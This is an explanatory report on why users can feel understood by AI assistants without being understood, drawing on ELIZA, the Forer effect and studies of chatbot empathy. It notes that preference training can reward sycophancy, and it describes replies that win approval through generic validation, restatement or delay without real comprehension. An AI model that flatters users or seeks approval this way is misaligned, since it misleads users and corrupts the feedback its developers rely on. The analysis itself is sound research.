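# The gap between feeling understood by an AI and actually being understood

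## What it means to be understood by an AI, and to feel understood

People who use AI assistants such as ChatGPT form an impression of whether the assistant understood them. Developers collect these impressions, as thumbs-up clicks and as choices between two replies, and use them to train later models. But people can feel understood when they were not, or feel misunderstood when they were understood. Finding out how often this happens requires separating several things that people usually lump together in everyday talk.

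A traveller asks an assistant to plan four days in Lisbon for two people, with at most €900 to spend after they arrive. The message doesn't mention that the traveller wants slow days, with one or two sights and a long lunch, because the last holiday became an exhausting tour of museums. Both the budget and the pace are part of the traveller's *intent*, which is what a person wants from an exchange, including the goals, constraints and preferences they did not state.

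*Felt understanding* is the traveller's own report that the assistant understood. *Comprehension of intent* is how closely the assistant's inferences match what the traveller meant, checked against something other than the traveller's impression of the reply. For example, a researcher could ask the traveller to write down the wish for slow days before the conversation, hide the note from the assistant, and compare it with the itinerary afterwards. *Task success* is whether the plan meets the traveller's goal, judged independently of how the conversation felt, for example by checking that the bookings come to less than €900 and that the museum opens on Mondays.

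In *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, Abbaschian (2026) defines a misunderstanding as a difference between the meaning the speaker intended (M) and the meaning the listener reconstructed (M̂) that reaches a threshold, d(M, M̂) ≥ τ. A difference reaches the threshold if it would lead the listener to act, commit or conclude differently from what the speaker sought. For example, whether the two travellers are a couple or colleagues doesn't affect the choice of museum, but it matters a good deal for the hotel room. The definition deliberately doesn't depend on whether anyone notices the misunderstanding. Abbaschian also concedes that nobody has direct access to what a speaker meant, so claims about intent need observable evidence, such as a later correction, the person's next action, the structure of the task or the person's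 own account.

Felt understanding and comprehension of intent can therefore vary separately, as four possible replies to the Lisbon request show.

| | The traveller feels understood | The traveller feels misread |
|---|---|---|
| **The assistant infers the intent correctly** | The plan has two sights a day and long lunches, and the traveller recognises the holiday they had in mind. | The same plan arrives as a bare list of times and prices. The traveller takes it for a stock template. |
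| **The assistant infers the intent wrongly** | The reply opens with a warm line about a well-earned rest, then schedules six sights a day. The traveller skims it and is pleased. | The reply schedules six sights a day, and the traveller sees the problem at once and objects. |

A traveller who objects to a plan gives the assistant a chance to fix it, but one who feels understood has no reason to object even when the plan is wrong, so the error goes unnoticed until the second exhausting afternoon. A correct plan that feels like a template causes a different problem, because a developer who learns only from approval will count it as a bad reply.

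An assistant can understand a user's intent and still fail at the task. It may infer the slow pace, respect the budget, and then recommend a guesthouse that closed last year. When Liang and Banks (2025), in *On the Same Page*, asked ChatGPT users about past conversations, one user made this distinction, saying that the AI had understood the situation but did not know the current tax law. An assistant can also succeed by luck, if it has inferred nothing about pace but its default itinerary happens to be leisurely.

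### The chain from intent to training

The traveller has an intent and expresses it in a message. The system infers what the traveller wants and replies, the traveller forms an impression of the reply and rates it, and the rating is used to train a later model. Information can be lost at any of these steps.

People often begin to speak before they have settled what they mean, and they overestimate how visible their intentions are to others, so they say less than the listener needs. Abbaschian collects evidence for both habits from experiments on human conversation. The assistant therefore has to infer what the traveller's message leaves out, and it bases its reply on that inference. The reply leaves the traveller feeling understood, and perhaps also relieved to have a plan. The traveller can report that impression in a *satisfaction rating*, meaning a score, thumbs-up or similar approval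 for a reply or a conversation. Many people do not, and *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) cites evidence that people give AI models infrequent and low-quality feedback.

The traveller rates the plan on the evening they read it, weeks before they might arrive at a museum and find it closed, so the rating can only reflect how good the plan looks.

Developers train and rank models using *preference data*, which are records of which of two or more replies people liked better. They often do this through a reward model, a second model that predicts which reply people will prefer. If people tend to prefer replies that please them, this training can encourage *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users more than the facts or the users' interests warrant.

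### Research on feeling understood and being understood

Psychologists and linguists studied parts of this chain for decades before anyone could chat with a language model. They worked with couples, friends and strangers in conversation, and developed separate measures of whether people felt understood and whether they actually were.

Researchers who study close relationships call the feeling of being understood *perceived partner responsiveness*. Reis (2007), in *Steps toward the ripening of relationship science*, defines it as the belief that relationship partners are aware of, sensitive to and supportive of the self. It has three components: understanding (my partner knows what I am like), validation (my partner sees value in it) and caring (my partner will help when I need it). In one common questionnaire, described in *Adult attachment and relationship satisfaction among young adults*,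 people rate their agreement with twelve statements, such as "My partner understands me", from 1 to 7. The scale yields a single score, so a partner who mostly validates can score well without understanding much, and so could a chatbot rated on such a scale.

In many of the studies Reis reviews, people's belief that support was available predicted their well-being better than objective indicators of the support they received. In his own work with married couples, one spouse's positive regard contributed to the other's happiness only to the extent that the other felt it. In a survey of 819 people in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, patients who saw their doctor as responsive reported better health, even after the researchers controlled for general satisfaction with their care. Reis also notes that perceptions of support stem partly from what partners did, and that most people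 are tolerably accurate about how others feel about them. Still, feeling understood is a large part of what people want from a marriage, whereas for someone who wants a workable itinerary, the feeling is at best a sign that they will get one.

Psychologists measure how well one person actually understands another by *empathic accuracy*, which William Ickes defined as the ability to infer the specific content of another person's thoughts and feelings. Researchers record two people talking. Each then watches the recording, reports what they were thinking and feeling at particular moments, and infers what the other person was thinking and feeling. Independent raters compare these inferences with the other person's own reports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Study of Cognitive Empathy and Empathic Accuracy* reports that people score low, in the range of 25 to 35 percent, and are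 poor judges of how well they read others. Accuracy also tends to decline in long marriages.

Among people, feeling understood is loosely related to being understood. Reis, Lemay and Finkenauer (2017), in *Toward understanding understanding*, conclude from a review of the research that people's perceptions of being understood are "only modestly related" to others' actual understanding of them. *Messenger-based assessment of empathic accuracy in couples' smartphone communication* describes the association as heterogeneous across studies. *Feeling known predicts relationship satisfaction* cites earlier findings that people's beliefs about how well partners know each other often fail to predict how well they do, yet predict satisfaction better than actual knowledge does. These findings are about pairs of people, and a machine might do better or worse. But they mean we can't assume that feeling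 understood by an AI is a good measure of being understood. Even spouses with years of evidence can't reliably tell whether they are understood, and a user with ten minutes of text has no obvious advantage over them.

*Grounding* is how speakers establish that they have understood each other well enough to go on. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) describe two phases. One person presents an utterance, and the other accepts it by giving evidence of understanding. In their example, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She repeats "have a car?", he confirms, and only then does she answer no. Until he confirms, he has uttered the question but has not yet succeeded in asking it. Both parties aim for a shared belief that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes", which is much less than perfect understanding.

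People look for positive evidence that they have reached this standard, and Clark and Brennan name three common forms: acknowledgements such as "uh huh", continued attention, and a relevant next turn. An answer that fits the question is usually excellent evidence that the other person understood it. It is weaker evidence when it comes from a language model, which can produce a fluent, relevant reply to almost any request, whether or not it has inferred what the user left out. The Lisbon itinerary with six sights a day, for example, is a relevant answer. *Private Etymology* (2026), a paper on shared symbols in long-running conversations with AI, argues for separating a model's confident behaviour from evidence that an expression belongs to the pair's common ground.

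When people talk to each other, they catch many such errors through frequent repair. In a survey of twelve languages that Abbaschian cites, speakers initiated a repair about once every 1.4 minutes. People seem to do this less with machines. In an experiment by Corti and Gillespie, which Abbaschian also reports, participants talked with a conversational agent either through a text interface or through a human who spoke the agent's words aloud. They initiated fewer repairs over text, and fewer still when they knew the words came from an agent. Both conditions apply to how most people use an assistant, since they type to it and know it is a machine.

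### ELIZA

The first well-known program that made people feel understood without comprehending them was written by Joseph Weizenbaum at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) explains that the program scanned a typed sentence for keywords, used a template to split the sentence around the keyword, and reassembled the pieces into a reply. A template for "I am" followed by any words could turn "I am very unhappy these days" into a question about how long the person had been very unhappy these days. The template worked equally well if the words after "I am" were nonsense.

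ELIZA's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, which did much to make users feel understood. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a purpose in asking. Weizenbaum wrote that this assumption helps the speaker keep a "sense of being heard and understood". The speaker then credits the partner with background knowledge and insight that the speaker alone has supplied. Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that Weizenbaum had wanted to study this process, and that ELIZA was a platform for research on how people interpret machines. Weizenbaum's archive contains an outline for a paper he never published, about people who believe they are understood when the other party has understood "but a fragment" of what they said.

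The most famous story about ELIZA deserves some caution. Weizenbaum recalled in 1976 that his secretary, who had watched him build the program for months, began conversing with it, and *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (2024) quotes his conclusion that brief exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Riehm (2026), in *The Interpersonal ELIZA Effect*, points out that the source is Weizenbaum's own retrospective report and that historians have since revisited parts of the standard account. The program's rules are firmer evidence, because anyone can read them and confirm that ELIZA had no model of the user's meaning. It therefore did not understand the users who felt that it did. Current assistants often do recover what a person meant, so the gap between feeling understood and being understood has to be measured case by case.

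ELIZA also raised the question of whether a machine can understand anything at all. In 1980, the philosopher John Searle used his Chinese Room thought experiment to argue that following rules for manipulating symbols does not amount to understanding them, and he named ELIZA among the programs his argument covered. We don't need to settle that dispute to test an assistant's accuracy. Ickes defined empathic accuracy by its result, whatever psychological process produced it, and the same approach works for machines. A test can check whether an assistant infers that the traveller wants slow days, and readers who disagree about Searle's argument can compare the same itinerary with the traveller's note and reach the same score.

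### Perceived shared understanding with AI

In recent research, Liang and Banks call the feeling of being understood by an AI "perceived shared understanding". They define it as a person's interpretation of how far knowledge and meaning are shared, as distinct from any actual alignment between the person and the AI. They set aside whether the AI truly understands, and argue that the perception probably matters more socially.

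Their study drew on 162 ChatGPT users, most of them from a university participant pool. Each pasted in part of a past conversation (74 successful, 88 unsuccessful) and described how they and the AI had seemed to understand the situation similarly and differently. The descriptions fell into eight themes. Five appeared in accounts of both similar and differing understanding: fluency (grasping words and intentions), aligned operation (sharing goals and approach), fluidity of the exchange, awareness of context, and satisfaction with the outcome. The other three appeared only in accounts of differing understanding: missing humanlike abilities, technical limits, and suspicion of the AI's answers. One user complained that a suggested road trip was "a bit unrealistic".

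That list includes satisfaction with the outcome as part of felt understanding. When people say an AI understood them, they may partly mean that they liked what it produced. A high correlation between felt understanding and satisfaction would then be unsurprising, and it would be little evidence that the system had understood what anyone intended.

In *SENSE-7* (2025), a study of perceived empathy in long conversations with AI, participants most often ranked cognitive understanding as the most important factor in an empathic agent (28.1 percent of first-place rankings, against 19.3 percent for the appropriateness of responses). They expected the agent to connect separate messages and work out their actual intentions, but could judge whether it had done so only from what appeared on the screen. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026),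 participants credited chatbots with understanding when the chatbots engaged with their situation in depth, remembered relevant details or named feelings they had not stated, even though they did not believe the chatbots cared about them.

Some of those cues are better evidence than others. Riehm distinguishes them by *demonstrated understanding*, which is what a responder says about a person that can be checked against the person's own account. "You are someone who needs honesty" is true of nearly everyone, so agreeing with it establishes nothing. A claim about why someone went quiet at a particular moment can be wrong, and the person can correct it. Riehm's account is a theory with no data so far, but the criterion applies easily to the Lisbon request. If the assistant only promises a memorable trip, the traveller has nothing to dispute. Writing "I've assumed you want a full programme each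 day" would show them a specific error they could correct before booking.

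## What makes a person feel understood by a reply

A man writes to an assistant: "My sister wants to move in with me for three months after her divorce, and I don't know how to answer her." He has already decided to say no and wants help saying it kindly. But "I don't know how to answer her" could also mean that he hasn't decided, and an assistant that reads it that way has misunderstood him. Its reply will probably still contain several of the things that make people feel understood. The more often those things appear in replies that misread him, the weaker his feeling is as evidence that the assistant understood him.

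### The cues

The simplest cue is restatement. "Your sister has asked to stay for three months, and you're unsure how to respond" repeats the ambiguity in his message, so an assistant could write it under either reading. ELIZA's templates could do nearly as much. A paraphrase that departs from his wording is more useful. If the assistant writes "You're trying to decide whether to let her stay", he can see the mistake and correct it. But the chance of a visible mistake also makes this kind of paraphrase riskier for an assistant that is trying to please him.

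Naming an emotion is similarly weak evidence of understanding when the emotion is easy to predict. If a man writes that his sister needs somewhere to live, "It sounds as if you feel guilty" is a good guess whether he means to say yes or no. The guess may well be right, and he may be glad to see the feeling put into words, but an assistant that misunderstood what he wants would make the same guess. Naming a less predictable emotion, such as relief that she finally left her husband, would be better evidence, because a careless reader would be unlikely to guess it.

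Validation is easier still to produce without understanding, because a reply can approve of a feeling without identifying it. In an example from *Do people want empathy from AI?*, ChatGPT tells a researcher whose paper has just been rejected that "you're doing great by continuing to push forward, even when it's tough". The same line would suit someone training for a marathon, or the man's sister. Validation is informative only when it includes reasons. "You only got the flat to yourself last year, so of course you don't want to give it up" makes a claim about why he feels as he does, which could be false.

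Questions vary more than the other cues in how much understanding they show. ELIZA could turn a patient's own words into a question without grasping them, and "How does that make you feel?" can follow nearly any message. But an assistant that asks "Have you decided, or would you like help deciding?" must have noticed that the user's message can be read two ways. The question also shows that the assistant doesn't yet know what the user wants. Whether clarifying questions lead to better answers is a separate matter.

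People who are not involved in a conversation respond to these cues too. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) asked 556 participants to compare AI and human replies to other people's accounts of their experiences. The participants thought the AI replies conveyed more understanding, validation and care, even when the human replies came from trained crisis responders. They could judge how well a reply fitted the written account, but they couldn't know what the writer had left out, so their ratings can't show whether the AI inferred it.

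### Statements that fit almost anyone

The psychologist Bertram Forer gave the best-known demonstration that people can feel understood by a text that contains no information about them. In a 1949 paper, he described giving 39 psychology students a personality test and, a week later, a written sketch supposedly based on their individual answers. Every student received the same 13 statements, most of them from a newsstand astrology book, including that the student tended to be self-critical and that the student was sometimes sociable and sometimes reserved. Before learning of the trick, the students rated how well the sketch captured their personality on a scale from 0 to 5, and the average was about 4.3. Psychologists now call this the Forer effect, or the Barnum effect, after the showman P. T. Barnum.

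The sketches were probably accurate, since most people are self-critical at times. But the students mistakenly treated that accuracy as evidence that the test had detected something about them, when they would have received the same description whatever they had answered.

A chatbot can make this mistake easier by attaching a general statement to details from the user's message. "You care about your sister, but you also need a home that feels like your own" would apply to most people who have a sister and a home. It looks more personal than anything in Forer's sketch because it mentions the sister, whom the man had told the chatbot about.

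### Can some replies not be faked?

Kaj Sotala, in *You can validly be seen and validated by a chatbot*, argues that some ways of making a person feel understood can't be faked, because the reply has to refer to what the person had in mind. His example is a conversation with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in which he described an idea for an essay about "psychological charge", his term for an extra emotional reaction that sometimes comes with recognising that something is bad. For instance, one person might feel worthless after noticing a mistake that another would simply fix. Claude replied that this resembled "emotional fusion", a term from Acceptance and Commitment Therapy for being so caught up in an emotional reaction that it gets in the way of acting effectively. Sotala had not mentioned the therapy in the conversation, but he had already connected the two ideas in at least two earlier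 essays.

Sotala generalises from this example. Suppose a speaker explains how A relates to B, and the listener brings up C, which the speaker also connects with them. The listener would be unlikely to bring up C if they had taken the speaker's words to mean something unrelated. The argument holds whether or not the listener is conscious, and Sotala thinks it covers emotions as well as ideas. A listener who says "I imagine you might be worried about C", and is right about a worry the speaker never mentioned, seems to have a working model of what matters to that speaker.

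Forer's sketch also contained things the students had not mentioned and agreed were true, so being unmentioned and correct is not enough. C also has to be something that a listener who had misunderstood would be unlikely to say. "You may be worried that she'll never leave" fails this test because people have that worry about most relatives who come to stay. Emotional fusion does much better because few conversations call for the term, and Sotala could compare Claude's suggestion with essays he had already written. But an assistant that had noticed only that he was writing about disproportionate emotions might have suggested a well-known therapy that deals with them. The match is therefore strong evidence that Claude had identified the right topic, and somewhat weaker evidence that it had understood his particular distinction.

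Sotala believes the evidence can be stronger when a reply points out a connection, D, that the person had never noticed but immediately recognises as correct. In one respect, though, it is weaker. He could check C against his earlier essays, but he has no earlier record of D, so at first he has only his sense that it fits, which Forer's students also had. Sotala compares the situation to two people describing a landscape, where one mentions a path and the other goes back and finds it. Similarly, a person could test D by checking whether it holds for examples they never gave the chatbot.

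Sotala also concedes that some of the replies that moved him were easy to produce. When he wrote that he kept running into the same problem and wondered what the point was, Claude answered that it heard "both frustration and exhaustion". He remarks that a programmer could have hardcoded that response into a chatbot in the 1960s. He still found it a relief, so a reply can do someone good without being evidence that the chatbot understood them.

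### How much the feeling should change a person's mind

The difference between Sotala's case and Forer's comes down to how often people feel understood when they have been misread. Some illustrative numbers, which don't come from any study, make this easier to see. Suppose an assistant understands its users in 70 percent of conversations, and 90 percent of the users it understands feel understood. Suppose also that its replies rely on cues that are easy to produce, so that 60 percent of the users it misreads feel understood as well. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a user who feels understood really was understood is

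(0.9 × 0.7) / (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.63 / 0.81 ≈ 78 percent.

Feeling understood raises the probability that the user was actually understood by only eight percentage points. If instead 10 percent of misread users feel understood, the last term in the denominator falls to 0.03 and the probability is about 95 percent. The table shows the same calculation for 1,000 conversations, where the assistant understood the user in 700 of them.

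| Illustrative case | Understood, and feel it | Misread, but feel understood | Chance that a user who feels understood was understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreadings often produce the feeling | 630 of 700 | 180 of 300 | about 78% |
| Misreadings rarely produce the feeling | 630 of 700 | 30 of 300 | about 95% |

Nearly all of the improvement has to come from fewer misread users feeling understood. If the share of understood users who felt understood rose from 90 to 100 percent, the 78 percent in the first row would rise only to about 80. Making every reply warmer could make the feeling a less reliable sign of being understood. If warmth led all of the understood users and 90 percent of the misread users to feel understood, more users would have the feeling than before, but it would indicate only a 72 percent chance of having been understood, barely above the 70 percent rate among all users.

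The first row also implies that complaints deserve more weight than praise. The assistant understood 70 of the 190 users who don't feel understood, or 37 percent. Not feeling understood therefore lowers the probability that the assistant understood the user by 33 points, while feeling understood raises it by eight.

### Why people think they were clear

A user's impression of being understood doesn't begin with the reply. Most people already overestimate how much of their meaning their own words conveyed.

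In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, Keysar and Henly (2002) asked 40 speakers to read ambiguous sentences to a listener while trying to convey one particular meaning. In "Angela shot the man with the gun", for example, either Angela or the man could have the gun. The speakers knew that the sentences were ambiguous. But according to the Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper, they believed that listeners understood them 72 percent of the time, when the true figure was 61 percent. Listeners were just as confident when they had misunderstood as when they had understood.

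The experiment also provides measured values for the calculation above. Speakers believed they had been understood in 46 percent of the cases where the listener had misunderstood, and doubted it in 12 percent of the cases where the listener had understood. (The university's news report, Schonwlad's *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, instead gives 46 percent as the share of misunderstandings among the cases where speakers felt understood. That is inconsistent with the other figures, whereas the reading used here gives the reported 72 percent, as 88 percent of 61 plus 46 percent of 39.) Speakers who believed they had been understood were therefore right about 75 percent of the time. Listeners understood 61 percent of all sentences, so the belief carried some information, but not a great deal.

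Keysar and Henly conclude that the act of speaking makes people overestimate how well they are understood. In a second experiment, 37 people who also knew the intended meanings listened to recordings of the speakers and guessed how often the listeners had understood. They guessed 56 percent, slightly too low, so the speakers' overconfidence can't be due only to knowing what they meant and failing to hear the other meaning. Keysar suggests that the effort of speaking makes it harder for speakers to notice that their words are unclear, and that they have an illusion of control over what they convey. Speakers were more overconfident about sentences like the one about Angela, where intonation might seem to help, than about sentences with a single ambiguous word.

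Text removes intonation, and people don't fully allow for this. In 2005, Justin Kruger and colleagues published experiments in which participants sent each other sarcastic and serious statements by voice or email. With both, senders expected the other person to identify the tone about 78 percent of the time. Listeners were right roughly three-quarters of the time, but email readers were right only 56 percent of the time, when guessing would have given them 50. Kruger and colleagues attributed the email senders' overconfidence to egocentrism, meaning that senders hear the intended tone in their heads as they type and find it hard to imagine reading the message without it.

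The effect extends beyond two-way ambiguities in a Chicago laboratory. Language Log's *Illusions of understanding* quotes a later study in which Chinese speakers thought that listeners understood them 70 percent of the time, 26 percentage points too high. The overestimation persisted when the listeners were Americans who didn't know Chinese. Hospitals have a more serious version of the problem. The University of Chicago laboratory's research page describes interns who handed over patients at the end of a shift. For 60 percent of the patients, the incoming intern did not pick out the information that the departing intern considered most important, yet the interns thought the handovers had gone well.

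The man with the sister is in much the same position as Kruger's email senders. To him, "I don't know how to answer her" plainly means that he is looking for the right words. If the assistant offers to help him "work out how to answer her", he may take that as confirmation that it understood him, because he reads the same meaning into the reply.

### The believed source of a reply

The feeling also depends on who people think they are talking to. The review *AI-Generated Empathy* reports that people rate AI-written text as more empathic than human-written text, but rate a text as less empathic if they believe an AI wrote it. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) found the first effect in two experiments, in which participants rated AI-written relationship advice higher than human-written advice on cognitive empathy, or understanding another person's perspective. To isolate the second effect,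 researchers have to keep the text the same and change only its stated author.

Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (2026), measured how close 492 university students in Germany felt to an online partner. Each student answered a series of questions, read the partner's answers to the same questions, and then rated their closeness by choosing among nine pictures of overlapping circles. The students believed the exchange was live, but other students or Google's PaLM 2 model, writing as fictional students, had prepared the partner's answers beforehand. In the conversations about personal topics, students who believed their partner was human gave an average closeness rating of 4.17, while those who believed it was an AI gave 3.72, even though both groups read the same sets of answers. Students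 who believed they had an AI partner also wrote answers about 8 percent shorter, and Kleinert and colleagues suspect that they were less motivated to engage.

The partner's answers already existed, so they could not reflect anything a student wrote, and this matters more here than the label does. Yet closeness rose by at least a point or so in every condition. Closeness is not the same as feeling understood, and the partners were talking about themselves rather than commenting on the student. But the students evidently felt closer to a partner who had read nothing they wrote. They also felt closer to partners who disclosed more about themselves, which may be why the AI's answers produced more closeness than the human ones on personal topics (4.48 against 3.85) when the students thought both came from people.

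Other researchers have found the same penalty for an AI label, including Yin, Jia and Wakslak in a 2024 study of whether people feel heard. The penalty seems to apply less to understanding than to other parts of empathy. British Friends of the Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* describes experiments in which participants preferred AI-written replies that were labelled as human. The preference was especially strong when the replies emphasised shared feeling and care, and weaker when they emphasised cognitive understanding.

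*Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports a label effect in the opposite direction. In the first study, 600 employed adults in the United States imagined arriving late for work and listened to a supervisor being rude to them. They wrote about the incident to either a coworker or an AI system, and then all heard the same recorded message of support. Those who believed it came from an AI were less afraid of being judged (3.00 versus 3.45 on a five-point scale) and less anxious. In a later study, 499 participants described a bad encounter they had actually had to the same chatbot, which the researchers presented to half of them as a person at a support hotline. On a scale where 50 meant "as empathetic as I expected", the chatbot scored 71.9 when participants knew it was an AI and 65.5 when they thought it was a person.

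These results don't really conflict with Kleinert's, because the participants were answering different questions. Before the conversation, Raveendhran and Foulk's participants had rated AI's capacity for empathy at 2.77 out of 7, against 6.18 for humans. A reply can far exceed a low expectation and still be no more empathic than one that barely exceeds a high expectation. People may also feel less close to a machine for the same reason that they don't mind what it thinks of them. Neither team asked whether participants felt that the partner or supporter had understood what they meant. Still, the results show that a rating of an AI reply partly measures what people expected of AI, which can change with their experience or with how a company advertises its model.

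The wording of the question probably also explains why people sometimes prefer talking to a chatbot while considering it less empathic. *The Illusion of Empathy* (Liu, Giorgi and colleagues, 2024) analysed 155 conversations about news articles, 96 of them with chatbots based on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Participants rated the chatbots higher than people for the quality of the conversation but lower for empathy, at 4.04 out of 7 against 5.42. The empathy question was whether the partner had "genuine empathy", and a label on the screen identified the bots, so someone who thinks machines have no feelings could have answered without reading the conversation. When participants instead rated whether their partner could see their point of view, the gap was much smaller, at 2.33 for chatbots and 2.66 for people on a scale from 0 to 4. The label may not fully explain the lower empathy ratings, because GPT-4o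 also judged the chatbots less empathic without being told which speakers were bots, though it may have recognised their style. The chatbots also used much older models than people use now, and were instructed to keep each reply to a sentence or two.

In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) asked participants to imagine a situation, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died, and then pick a reply from a deck marked "human" or one marked "AI". The labels were truthful, so the text differed along with the source. In the first three studies, participants chose the human deck 57 to 62 percent of the time but rated the AI replies higher. On a seven-point measure of feeling heard, AI replies scored about 0.8 points higher in the second study but only 0.2 points higher in the third, which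 used human replies selected for their quality. The measure averaged ratings of feeling comforted, cared for and validated, and had no item about understanding. All the replies in these three studies addressed the imagined situation rather than anything the participant had written.

Participants also thought that more effort had gone into the AI replies. In the second study, a reply that scored one point higher for effort scored about 0.9 points higher for feeling heard. This is only a correlation, and people may infer effort from a reply they already like. But a system can also appear to make an effort, for instance by taking longer to answer.

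For *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) delayed GPT-4o's replies by 2, 9 or 20 seconds while 240 participants used it for writing and advice tasks. The same model answered in every condition, so the delay did not improve the replies. Participants who waited 9 or 20 seconds still rated the replies as more thoughtful (about 6.1 out of 7, against 5.8 after 2 seconds), and those who waited 9 seconds also rated them as more useful than the 2-second group did. Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, about 31 percent took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. The delay had no significant effect on ratings of whether the assistant had correctly grasped the task. People's ratings of comprehension may therefore be harder to sway than their ratings of thoughtfulness, but they are still impressions and don't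 establish whether the AI understood.

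## Felt understanding and accuracy in emotional conversations

To find out whether feeling understood corresponds to being understood, researchers need three records of the same conversation: what the system inferred, what the person felt or meant, and how well the person thought the system understood them. Most studies of chatbots collect only the last. Researchers have come closest to collecting all three in emotional conversations, because people can rate their own emotions on standard scales and a system can try to predict those ratings.

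### Hidden estimates of emotion

Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, studied a conversational agent that 19 adults in the United States used for 14 days. In each session, a participant described something that had happened to them. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, estimated three aspects of their emotional state: valence (how pleasant it was), arousal (how keyed up they were) and dominance (how much in control they felt). The participant rated the same three aspects on nine-point scales. The agent then discussed the event with them, usually in under three minutes, and suggested something to try. Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well the agent had understood them.

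Felt understanding averaged 5.45 over 1,093 sessions. The agent estimated valence fairly well and arousal poorly, but the size of its errors had little relation to how well understood people felt. If people felt better understood when the estimates were closer, the correlation between error size and felt understanding would be negative. Quan and colleagues report three correlations, and the 95 percent confidence interval for each includes zero.

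| | Average error (nine-point scale) | Correlation of estimate with self-report | Correlation of error with felt understanding (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 1.20 | 0.68 | −0.17 to 0.15 |
| Dominance | 1.30 | 0.54 | −0.05 to 0.26 |
| Arousal | 1.65 | 0.24 | −0.08 to 0.13 |

The valence interval allows for a weak link in the expected direction, but even at −0.17, accuracy would explain only about 3 percent of the variation in felt understanding. Most of the dominance interval is above zero, so participants may have felt slightly better understood when the estimate was further off.

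The main limit of this result is that participants judged the conversation and never saw the estimates. An agent can talk sensibly about someone's exam even if its estimate of their arousal is two points off. The estimates had some influence on what the agent said, since it used the same analysis of the event to choose what kind of advice to give. But when participants rated its understanding at 4 or below, the agent asked for corrections about their emotions, the context of the event, things it should have remembered and the kind of support they wanted. The last three are closer to what people mean by understanding than an arousal score is.

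*PAIR* is therefore good evidence that developers can't use a user's rating to judge whether the system's emotion estimates are right. It is weaker evidence about whether users notice when an agent misreads what they tell it. In interviews, eight of the 19 users had noticed the agent getting the strength of a feeling wrong. One said it took her emotions "way too extreme".

The participants also thought the agent had got to know them, rating its learning over time at 5.37 out of 7 at the end of the study. However, its errors on valence had not fallen reliably over the two weeks, and 12 participants said it forgot things. The participants had also changed how they talked to it. One learned to state emotions explicitly, and another couldn't separate improvements in the system from improvements in how she used it. An assistant may therefore seem to understand someone better after two weeks partly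 because the person has learned how to write for it.

### What goes into the rating

A rating of felt understanding may also be hard to separate from a general liking for the conversation. In *SENSE-7*, 109 employees of a large technology company rated AI models on seven aspects of empathy after each of 695 conversations. These included whether the model recognised their perspective and goals, showed concern for them, and remembered what they had said. The seven ratings were closely correlated (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency, was 0.94 out of a maximum of 1), so people who thought the model cared also tended to think it understood.

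That overall score correlated at 0.62 with participants' agreement that they had completed their task successfully. This is weak evidence that felt understanding tracks actual success, because participants gave both ratings, one after the other, and nobody checked the task separately. Someone pleased with a flawed plan would have rated both highly.

Conversations with at least one reply that the participant rated as poor scored about 0.66 points lower overall on the five-point scale, after the researchers controlled for the model and the participant's characteristics. In one conversation, a participant asked for prescriptive guidance on losing weight and preparing for a week-long backpacking trip. The model offered general tips, and the participant had to correct it four times before getting a detailed plan. The participant could see that the model had misread the request because the reply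 clearly didn't match it.

A reader would have trouble inferring these impressions from the transcript. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict perceived empathy on five levels for 672 of the conversations, it chose the right level 48.7 percent of the time. Always answering "very good" would have been right 46.7 percent of the time, because participants gave that rating to 314 of the conversations. GPT-4o's predictions partly matched the order of participants' ratings (a rank correlation of 0.37), but participants' comments often referred to expectations they had never typed.

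### Reading emotions and predicting preferences

Recognising what someone feels and knowing which reply they want are largely separate skills, at least in current models. For *AttuneBench*, Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) collected 200 conversations between 11 people and various chatbots, on subjects such as debt, siblings and dating. The participants tagged shifts in their mood with words from a list of 20 emotions. At each turn they also compared three replies: the chatbot's original, a version it wrote after learning their preferences, and one they wrote themselves. Eleven newer models then tried to predict both the tags and the preferences from the conversations.

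Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro read emotions best, on a score that gives partial credit for near misses. But it predicted which of two replies the participant preferred only 50.3 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Claude Opus 4.7 predicted preferences best, at 64.6 percent, but ranked eighth of 11 at reading emotions. Across all 2,200 combinations of model and conversation, the correlation between the two scores was −0.04. In conversations that left participants in a worse mood, the models were worst at reading emotions but best at predicting preferences.

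Participants said what they were mostly looking for, such as a chance to vent or help with a decision. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was the best at identifying these goals, with an overlap score of 0.71 out of 1, but it picked the participant's preferred reply out of three only 47 percent of the time. Knowing someone's goal evidently isn't enough to predict which reply they will prefer.

The skills may be more closely related than the near-zero correlation suggests, because the emotion test was weak. On exact matches, every model scored between 0.11 and 0.14 out of 1, and a measure that barely distinguishes the models can't correlate strongly with anything. The list of emotions has no word for sadness or relief, so participants sometimes had to choose an approximate tag. Their preferences were noisy too. When one participant returned weeks later to predict the answers for their own earlier conversation,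 they matched only 60 percent of their original preferences.

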